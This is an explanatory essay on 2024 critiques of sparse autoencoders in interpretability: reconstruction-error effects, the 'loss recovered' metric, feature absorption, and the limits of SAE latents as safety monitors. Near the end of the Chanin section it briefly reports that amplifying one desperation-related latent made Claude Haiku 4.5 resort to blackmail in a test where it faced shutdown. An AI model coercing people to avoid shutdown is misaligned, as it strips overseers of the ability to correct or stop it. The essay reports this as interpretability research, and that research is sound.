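# Three 2024 critiques of sparse autoencoders and the superposition hypothesis

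## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the claim in dispute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to analyse the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from the workings of its parts. An SAE rewrites each snapshot of the model's activity as a sum of a few components chosen from thousands or millions. Many of these components have a recognisable meaning, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. By 2024 SAEs dominated the field, and many who worked on them hoped that the components were the units in which the model itself computes. Three pieces of work from that year gave reasons for doubt: a post by Wes Gurnee in March, Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) in June, and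 *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, in September. Understanding these critiques requires knowing the two hypotheses about how networks store information on which the hope rested.

### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, then outputs a probability for every possible next token. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, this list has 768 numbers. Most of the work in this dispute concerns the residual stream, which is the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Each layer reads from this sum and adds to it.

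A list of 768 numbers can also be treated as an arrow in a 768-dimensional space, with a length and a direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

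Most neurons in language models don't stand for a single thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions that add together in activation space, and a direction can involve many neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not an SAE finds it. In the notation of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature *i* has a direction W_i, and when features 1 and 2 are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

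A decent argument for expecting this is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron can pick out a direction in one step, while a more complicated encoding would take several. Older evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Chris Olah, one of the *Toy Models* team, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the formula conflates two ideas, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features add and scale. He thought the second was much deeper, and expected most interpretability work to hold up even if the first was false.

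A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions for features that are rarely active together. This causes interference, because an active feature makes other features look slightly active.

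Three features in a plane, A, B and C, can show how superposition works. Their directions have unit length and are 120 degrees apart, so every pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. With only two dimensions, these directions are far from orthogonal, but the mechanism is the same in a larger space. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

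| Active features | Raw readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the interference on B and C is negative and the ReLU removes all of it, so two dimensions represent three features without error. When A and B are both active, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5, and the ReLU cannot correct this. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is inactive most of the time. If each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then B or C is also active in about 10 percent of the cases where A is. If each is active on 50 percent of inputs, that figure rises to 75 percent.

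Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. Their toy network compresses a list of features *x* into fewer numbers and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With five features of varying importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 percent it kept all five, as a pentagon. The pentagon causes some positive interference between features, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove, so the network learned a slightly negative bias *b* to remove it. Without the ReLU, superposition gave no benefit. These results show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize" to larger networks.

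### What an SAE computes

If a model does store its features this way, one might recover them by searching for a large set of directions such that a few at a time suffice to rebuild any activation vector. An SAE is a cheap way to run that search. Given an activation vector *a*, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, produces a much longer list *f*. Each entry of *f* is a latent, one hidden unit of the SAE, which may or may not match a feature. The second line, the decoder, builds the reconstruction *â*. Each latent has its own column of W_dec, called its decoder direction, and adds that vector to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. The decoder is designed to resemble x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. If the SAE works as intended, the latents' activities are the feature strengths and the decoder directions are the feature directions.

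Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the difference between the activation vector and its rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty to which every active latent adds, where d_i is latent *i*'s decoder direction and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version. The factor ‖d_i‖ stops the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activities and lengthening its decoder directions to match. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) dropped the penalty, which shrinks all activities towards zero, and instead kept only the *k* largest latents on each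 token.

Neither term of the loss refers to the model's own features or to what the model goes on to do with the activation vector. Reconstruction and sparsity are proxies, and an SAE can easily satisfy both without finding those features. In the limiting case that Gao and colleagues give, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly by acting as a lookup table, with a separate latent for every possible vector. The proxies can also mislead in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their proxy measures but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify. They also say they do not know how to tell whether they have balanced the two terms correctly. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, and the case for SAEs has to come from examining the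 latents.

### Why hopes rose

That case was quite good. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, focusing on an SAE with 4,096 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98 percent of those on which it fires strongly. Forcing the latent on makes the model produce Arabic script. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script; the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. One of the team also scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

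Two further checks examined whether the latents reflect the model or only the text. An SAE trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights produced mostly latents that responded to single tokens or made little sense. When the team trained a second model from a different random start, the typical latent had a fairly close counterpart in it. The median correlation between their activities was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Replacing the layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of what the layer contributes to prediction, though the team told readers to treat this figure with caution. The team took "an agnostic position" on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

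Nobody knew whether the method would scale from one-layer models to useful ones. Templeton and colleagues answered that question in May 2024 by training SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, though the SAE had been trained only on text. When the team held that latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose. When the team held its activation high, the model invented an error message for correct code, and when they held it low, the model ignored a real bug.

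The team also found latents for deception, sycophancy and security flaws, which is largely why safety researchers cared. If they could list everything a model represents, they might be able to check the list for anything dangerous. But the team mostly tested whether a concept is present when its latent fires. It was harder to measure whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present, and the team did only a basic check of this, leaving the rest for later.

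### Feature splitting

Researchers saw a complication from the start. As an SAE grows, one general latent tends to be replaced by several more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. The SAE with 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 had many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" latent became two and then eleven as the SAE grew.

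Bricken and colleagues' hopeful reading was that there may be an ideal set of features in tight clusters, with a small SAE returning a summary of each cluster and a large one returning its members. SAE size would then be like the magnification of a microscope, and the choice of size would not matter much. The less hopeful reading is that the SAE's size, rather than the model, determines where one latent ends and the next begins. The splits do not settle which reading is right. Some of the finer latents correspond to real differences in prediction, as with the base64 digits, but the refinement was not a clean tree, because latents merged as well as split from one size to the next.

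### Three claims

Much of the argument about SAEs goes wrong because people defend one claim with evidence for another. At least three need separating:

- **Directions:** models represent some of their features as directions.
- **Matching:** the latents of a well-trained SAE are the model's features.
- **Completeness:** features of this kind account for all of the model's computation.

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is strong evidence for the directions claim. It is weaker evidence for matching, since a vector can steer a model sensibly without being one of the units the model uses. It is almost no evidence for completeness.

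Lewis Smith (2024) stated the completeness claim most clearly in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, although he doubted it. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. He distinguishes a weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent "some or many" features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or the vast majority of features this way. He accepts the weak hypothesis but argues that SAE research tends to make two further assumptions: that the strong hypothesis is true, and that each direction has a single meaning which people can understand in isolation. Together these assumptions imply that a long enough list of features would completely describe the model.

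His first doubt is about composition. If a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, a large enough SAE may learn nine latents, one per combination, instead of those six directions. This gives a longer list of latents but a worse understanding of the model. His next doubt is about variables that the model uses in its computation but that have no meaning in terms of the input, like the counter in a program's loop. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate such a latent probably won't be able to interpret it.

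Smith's deepest objection, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something tacitly, through the way its parts behave together, without any component that represents what it knows. A chess program may move its knights correctly without storing the rule anywhere. If it picks a move after a long search through possible continuations, the reasons for that move may not be stored anywhere inside it.

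This affects how to interpret what an SAE fails to find. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them, and inferred that many more features remained to be found. In the same Anthropic update, Olah used the model's knowledge of San Francisco coffee shops to infer that there were at least a hundred times more features, most of them perhaps too rare for any SAE to resolve. Smith replies that the inference works only if a model must have a direction for each thing it knows, which is the claim in dispute. That seems right, because latents would be missing whether the SAE was too small or the knowledge was never represented as directions.

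It is fairer to call completeness a working assumption than a published thesis. Smith was unsure how many people would defend it, and Templeton and colleagues said that the theory "still isn't that tested". But the plan to make a model safe by checking all of its features depends on completeness, while searching for one worrying representation requires only the directions claim. In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that its title should have said "is wrong", and that the view had become much less common. He still saw a use for SAEs as exploratory tools.

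None of the three 2024 critiques disputes the directions claim. Gurnee disputes completeness in practice, because the part of the activation vector that an SAE fails to rebuild affects the model's predictions more than its size would suggest. Chanin and colleagues dispute matching, because some latents that seem to detect a general property fail to fire on plain instances of it. Mendel disputes completeness in theory. He argues that even if an SAE found every feature direction correctly, a list of them would leave out how they are arranged relative to one another, such as the circle formed by the days of the week, and that the model probably uses this arrangement in its computation too.

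## Wes Gurnee on reconstruction errors

An SAE never reconstructs an activation vector exactly. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found that replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions changes the model's predictions far more than adding random noise of the same size as the error. If the error acted like random noise, it would have little effect on the predictions, and researchers could study the latents without worrying much about what the SAE leaves out.

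### The test

Take an activation vector *a* and its reconstruction *â*, which lie some distance ε apart. Gurnee ran the model with *a* in place, then with *â* instead, then with a random point at the same distance ε from *a*. The reconstruction term of the SAE's loss treats *â* and the random point as equally good. To see whether the model does too, he measured how far each substitution moved the next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence:

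D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

Here P(t) is the probability that the untouched model gives to token *t*, Q(t) is the probability after the substitution, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. Tokens with a low probability in the untouched model contribute little, because P(t) multiplies each term.

Gurnee tested SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. Depending on the layer, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstruction as for the random point. When he repeated the test on the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. He had expected a smaller effect, because replacing one attention layer's output changes only that layer's contribution, while replacing the residual stream replaces everything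 computed so far.

Shrinkage was one possible, mundane explanation, since the sparsity penalty makes reconstructions too short. But when Gurnee shortened the original vectors to the length of their reconstructions without changing their direction, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstructions to the correct length didn't help, so the problem is their direction. These tests rule out only uniform shrinkage. As discussed under Gurnee's post, the penalty may shrink some latents more than others, which would also change the direction.

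SAE errors on neighbouring tokens might also resemble one another and add up, while random errors cancel. To test this, Gurnee made the substitution at only the 32nd token in each sequence and tracked the next 16 tokens. The divergences were smaller overall, but at the 32nd token the reconstruction still caused more than twice the divergence that the random point did. The same was true at the next token in every layer except the last.

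Individual results varied a lot around the averages. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, many were about as harmful as a typical random point, but others were much worse. Tokens with unusually harmful reconstructions at one layer tended to have them at other layers too. Rare tokens were no worse than common ones, so the difficulty seems to depend on context.

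### How "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

A common score for SAEs gives little hint of any of this. "Loss recovered" compares the model's prediction loss in three conditions: the original model, the model with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, and the model with the activation vector set to zero. Suppose these losses are 2, 3 and 13. The SAE then recovers

(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 91%

of the loss, which sounds excellent. But a rise from 2 to 3 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 14 percent to 5 percent. And the reference point is absurdly low: guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the model with the zeroed vector does worse than chance. With a reference loss of 5 instead of 13, the same SAE would score 67 percent.

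In April 2024, Anthropic reported scores of 84 to 96 percent for SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer model. But when Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of one trained with about a tenth of the compute. Arthur Conmy, who works on SAEs, said his team used the zero reference mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. The usual alternative, substituting the average activation vector, requires choosing which texts to average over. Researchers still haven't settled on one reference, and Shi, Li and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that scores with different references need to be interpreted separately.

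Gurnee preferred KL divergence to loss because loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so an SAE could redistribute probability among the other tokens without changing the loss. A commenter objected that some of the differences in the other tokens' probabilities may be noise that nobody needs to explain. This objection is fair, and it makes the choice of baseline more important, because only a baseline can show how much divergence to expect from a harmless change.

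### A fairer baseline

Gurnee first guessed that his baseline might be a bad one. Activation vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the model may be largely insensitive to changes in the directions that vary little. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so much of it would then have little effect.

Suppose only 192 of the 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream affect its output. Random noise puts 25 percent of its energy (its squared length) into those directions. An SAE error is the difference between a real activation vector and the SAE's reconstruction of it, so it should fall mostly in directions where real vectors vary. If 75 percent of the error's energy is in the 192 directions, and damage is proportional to the energy there, the error does three times as much damage as random noise of the same length. That ratio is within the range Gurnee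 measured, and it would arise even if the SAE had no flaw other than the size of its error.

In October 2024, Lee and Heimersheim tested this explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They replaced uniform noise with the difference between two activation vectors from unrelated text, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, this difference is a combination of feature directions, because subtraction cancels any constant part of the vectors. They also tried differences between artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had earlier tried to make a realistic baseline by moving the original vector towards another one. The new baselines avoid a problem with that method, which partly erases the original vector and is unusually harmful for that reason alone.

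Lee and Heimersheim first reproduced Gurnee's gap with uniform noise, but it mostly closed against the new baselines. At layer 6, the reconstructions and the realistic differences had nearly the same effect, even for SAEs with quite different L0. Results at other layers were less clear-cut. In a longer write-up, Daniel Lee (2024) left open whether the baseline, the SAEs or something peculiar to certain layers was responsible. Later papers sometimes describe the effect as having disappeared, which slightly overstates the result.

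"Pathological" was probably the wrong word, at least for GPT-2 small, but the measurement still holds. According to the reply, SAE errors lie in directions that the model uses. They do about as much damage as swapping in pieces of other real activation vectors of the same length, as one would expect if the SAE were leaving out real features. A small reconstruction error still doesn't guarantee a small effect.

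One commenter under Gurnee's post took the original result as tentative evidence *for* SAEs. On this view, later layers read the activation vector along particular directions and filter out small readings as interference. Random noise changes every reading only slightly, so the filter removes it. An SAE that has learned the right directions but gets the strengths slightly wrong puts all its error into a few readings, and those pass through the filter. Gurnee liked the argument but thought the truth was more complicated, because the argument predicts that reconstructions always do worse than random points, and many of his reconstructions did not.

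### What the error contains

If the SAE is leaving out features, a larger SAE might find them. Olah suspected that most of Claude's features were too rare for any SAE to find, and he called the missing features "dark matter". In Anthropic's July 2024 update, he compared SAEs to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first. He suggested that the rarest features might include ones for particular people, such as himself, and ones for memorised passages.

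In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used "dark matter" to mean everything that an SAE fails to rebuild, and asked how much of it Olah's kind of explanation could cover. If an SAE only lacks latents for some features, its error is the sum of those features, and a fixed matrix can approximately recover that sum from the activation vector. Mistakes that the SAE introduces, such as activating the wrong latents, depend on the vector in a more complicated way. So they fitted the matrix that best predicted the error, and called the part it predicted linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

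They used much larger models than GPT-2 small, namely Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The matrix explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. As SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, the linear part of the error shrank. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell only somewhat in other layers. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

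Olah's rare features could account for the part of the error that shrinks as SAEs grow, but they don't readily account for the part that stays, which extra latents will never remove if the trend continues. Gao and colleagues had already found that reconstruction error falls towards a floor above zero as SAEs grow. Shi and colleagues point out that this floor and the nonlinear error concern different properties of the reconstruction. The floor that Engels and colleagues fitted lies above their nonlinear error, so some linear error would also remain in very large SAEs.

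Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of an SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the original SAE missed. Still, both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part cannot be dismissed as harmless. A slower and more thorough way of choosing the active latents cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

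A later result from *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) fits this picture. On Gemma 2, SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. Concentrating the latents on one subject seems to recover missing linear features and little else. It is still unclear what the remaining error consists of. One candidate is features that vary continuously along a curve or surface, which Gurnee had listed among his possible explanations and later studied at Anthropic.

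### Training on the output, and keeping the error

If distance is a poor guide to damage, one remedy is to stop training on distance. Braun, Taylor and colleagues, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction term in the SAE's loss with the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE. For a given L0, these "end-to-end" SAEs caused less than 45 percent of the loss increase of ordinary ones. The team compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small in detail:

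| What the SAE learns to match | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and all later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An SAE may produce the right output by learning a direction that exploits some later layer in a way the original model never does. The SAE trained to match only the output showed signs of this. Its activations in later layers were much further from the originals, and training from a different random start produced quite different latents. Matching the later layers as well fixed most of this, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

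Lee and Heimersheim found that pushing activations along the end-to-end SAEs' decoder directions affected the output no more than pushing them along an ordinary SAE's. Lee suspected that the output-only version keeps its KL divergence low partly by using regions of activation space that real activations don't occupy. The comparison held L0 roughly equal, which he thought might be unfair to end-to-end SAEs, since they explain more with the same number of latents. Still, if an SAE closes Gurnee's gap by training on the quantity he measured, its low KL divergence is no longer independent evidence of a faithful reconstruction. Braun and colleagues considered this objection and answered that a good explanation of a network *should* account for its performance.

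The other response is to include the error in the explanation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues traced how latents in different layers influence one another to produce a behaviour. They wrote each activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, and treated the error as one more component of the circuit. This preserves the whole activation but leaves the error unexplained. Anthropic noted in its summary of the paper that an SAE with no latents at all would give a perfectly sparse circuit consisting only of error terms.

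*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a write-up from an AI Safety Camp project, studies how Gemma 2 continues phrases such as "The girl that the assistants hate", where the correct next verb is "goes" rather than "go". The team replaced the residual stream's error terms at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers. Performance fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every component averaged. Restoring about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to carry information the model needs to compute those latents.

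The team favoured the idea that the model builds some features in steps across several layers, and that an SAE trained on one layer can't detect the intermediate steps. They also said the errors might contain ordinary features that the SAE had missed. A commenter suggested instead that removing the errors simply gives later layers an input unlike anything they normally receive. But inserting the errors from a sentence with the other verb form pushed the model towards that form, which suggests that the errors contain information about the sentence they came from.

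### Whether the latents steer the model

Reconstruction errors affect the model's output, but the latents might too, and the hope for SAEs depends on how much the latents do. In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Jack Lindsey zeroed or doubled individual active latents in a four-layer model and compared the rise in loss with the rise caused by other changes of the same size. Changing the latents had more effect than chance would predict, and he described them as high-leverage "levers" on the output. He called the results preliminary and noted that uniform noise was a weak baseline here too.

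Lee and Heimersheim found that every kind of SAE direction they tried beat uniform noise. Against realistic differences, some did better and some worse, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Using realistic differences as the baseline therefore makes the latents look less special, as well as making SAE errors look ordinary.

More recently, researchers have asked which latents matter for a particular output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that capture patterns in the input from those whose main role is to influence the next token, and warns against choosing latents for steering by looking only at the texts that activate them. In May 2026, Anthropic gave an example using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation in a model's layers. Two latents responded to the word "green" and favoured green-related tokens. When researchers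 asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent concerned numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's code for green into the code for blue.

The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt, and the team had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On their scale, 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activated each latent, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the tokens each latent favours and the later latents it feeds into improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and the team chose them to be confusing, but safety audits can involve equally confusing cases. For example, of several latents related to desperation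 in Claude Haiku 4.5, only one made the model resort to blackmail when amplified in a test where it faced shutdown.

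## David Chanin and colleagues on features that fail to fire

An SAE can reconstruct an activation vector perfectly and still mislead people who interpret its latents. Chanin and colleagues found that a latent for a general property may fail to fire on clear instances of it, because a more specific latent supplies the general property's direction on those inputs. They called this feature absorption. It is harder to notice than the errors Gurnee measured because it lowers the SAE's loss.

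### The word "short"

Their main example comes from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One of these SAEs, trained on layer 3 of the 2-billion-parameter model, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, and it fires on most of them, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires instead.

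The model can still output S as the first letter of "short" when a prompt gives it a few worked examples and asks for the letter. To find out which latent carries this information, the team set individual latents to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place so that only the change to the latent could affect the answer. Setting latent 1085 to zero had an effect of more than 6, while the effect for every other latent was well below 0.5.

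Latent 1085 might affect spelling only because it identifies the word, which the model needs in order to spell it. To check this, the team trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property in activation vectors, and used it to find the "starts with S" direction. They then removed that direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. The latent no longer had a significant effect, so the spelling information was in the part they had removed.

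The cosine similarity between latent 1085 and the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of that for latent 6510, the main latent. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would.

### Why training favours absorption

Let f₁ be the direction for a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and f₂ the direction for a child feature, such as "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The child implies the parent, so an input can contain f₁ alone, f₁ + f₂, or neither. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with an adjustable degree of absorption *d*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

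| | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | f₁ − d f₂ | f₂ |
| Decoder direction | f₁ | f₂ + d f₁ |
| Activity when the input is f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Activity when the input is f₁ + f₂ | 1 − d | 1 |

When both features are present, the reconstruction is

(1 − d) f₁ + (f₂ + d f₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is perfect for every value of *d*. The sparsity cost does change. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is, the average total activity of the two latents is

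p₁₁(2 − d) + p₁₀

With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, this falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Minimising the loss therefore pushes *d* up.

This formula ignores the length of the decoder directions, which many SAEs include in the penalty. The child latent's decoder direction has length √(1 + d²), so the cost becomes

p₁₁(1 − d + √(1 + d²)) + p₁₀

At full absorption this is about 0.27, still less than 0.30. The saving is smaller but never disappears, for the same reason that the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides combined.

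The proof compares only solutions of this one form, so it doesn't show that training will find them. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does on an artificial dataset of four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature appeared only alongside another, with the same probabilities as above, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and recovered the other two features. Training also favors absorption in SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active instead of using a sparsity penalty, because absorption frees a place for another latent. The team found absorption in these SAEs too.

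Real features probably vary in strength, which can cause what the team called partial absorption. The child latent always adds the two directions in the same proportion, so the parent latent has to make up any difference. In one toy run, the parent latent's activity was 0.22 when both features had strength 1. It fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and to zero at 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, so the child need not always imply the parent.

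Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the term a second meaning in *HiPACE*. They use it for cases where one latent for fruit replaces separate child latents for apples, bananas and pears. If *k* of the children are active, each active latent adds a penalty of λ, and each child differs from the parent fruit latent by a vector of length α, then using the single latent gives a lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). In these cases the specific latents disappear, whereas in the "short" case the general latent fails to fire on some inputs.

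### The first-letter experiment

First letters make a convenient test because the right answer is known for every token. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each letter and picked the latent whose encoder direction best matched the probe. They scored both by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected tokens that start with the letter) and recall (the share of tokens starting with the letter that are selected). Latent 6510 scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

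No SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the latents were precise but missed many tokens, while at high L0 they detected more tokens but also fired on many wrong ones. Average scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied by letter.

The comparison favours the probes, which learn from labels that SAEs never see. A latent could also miss tokens for harmless reasons. In one SAE, for instance, feature splitting had produced one latent for lower-case "l" and another for capital "L". The team therefore measured absorption separately:

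1. They found the main latents for each letter by training a classifier on the most useful latents. They counted an additional latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03.
2. They collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent.
3. They estimated how much each latent contributed to the model's answer on those tokens.
4. They counted an absorption if the top latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025.

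The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe correctly classified as starting with that letter. The team chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but says a wide range of values works about as well, such as anything from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in step 4.

The metric probably underestimates the problem because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changes at the original word have little effect. Later versions avoid this by measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. For example, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires the absorbing latent to supply at least 40 percent, and applies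 the test to families of concepts as well as letters.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption rates were higher in SAEs with more latents or lower L0. This is a problem because adding latents is the obvious way to find missing features, and a low L0 keeps explanations short.

### Whether spelling is a special case

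Spelling may be an unrepresentative test of absorption. A word's first letter never changes, so any latent specific to one word implies a first letter, and absorption is favored when a specific latent implies a general property. Few other properties are always implied by so many specific features.

In its August 2024 update, Anthropic gave the example of a "flower" latent that might fire on a description of one flower but not another. The team said such mismatches were common, and that either the latents or people's interpretations of them must be imprecise.

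Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, using a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. So absorption also occurs outside spelling, though it is less clear how common it is for other kinds of feature.

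Bloom also argued that absorption is a measurement error in the SAE and not a fact about the model. The experiment on "short" supports him. The probe could detect "starts with S" in the activation vector, and the model used that direction to answer, but latent 6510 did not match the feature. This supports the idea that models represent features as directions, and it suggests that a better training method might help. However, someone who relies on an existing SAE to monitor a "deception" latent usually has no probe to reveal which kinds of deception the latent misses.

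Anthropic had already found such large gaps in July 2024, two months before the absorption paper. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson studied how often latents in Claude 3 Sonnet fire when their concept is present, which they called sensitivity. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each of four concepts that Anthropic had used to showcase its SAEs. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to study. For the other three (brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions), the showcased latents failed to fire in most of the relevant snippets. The brain science latent didn't fire anywhere in a passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue, which Claude had rated 10 out of 10.

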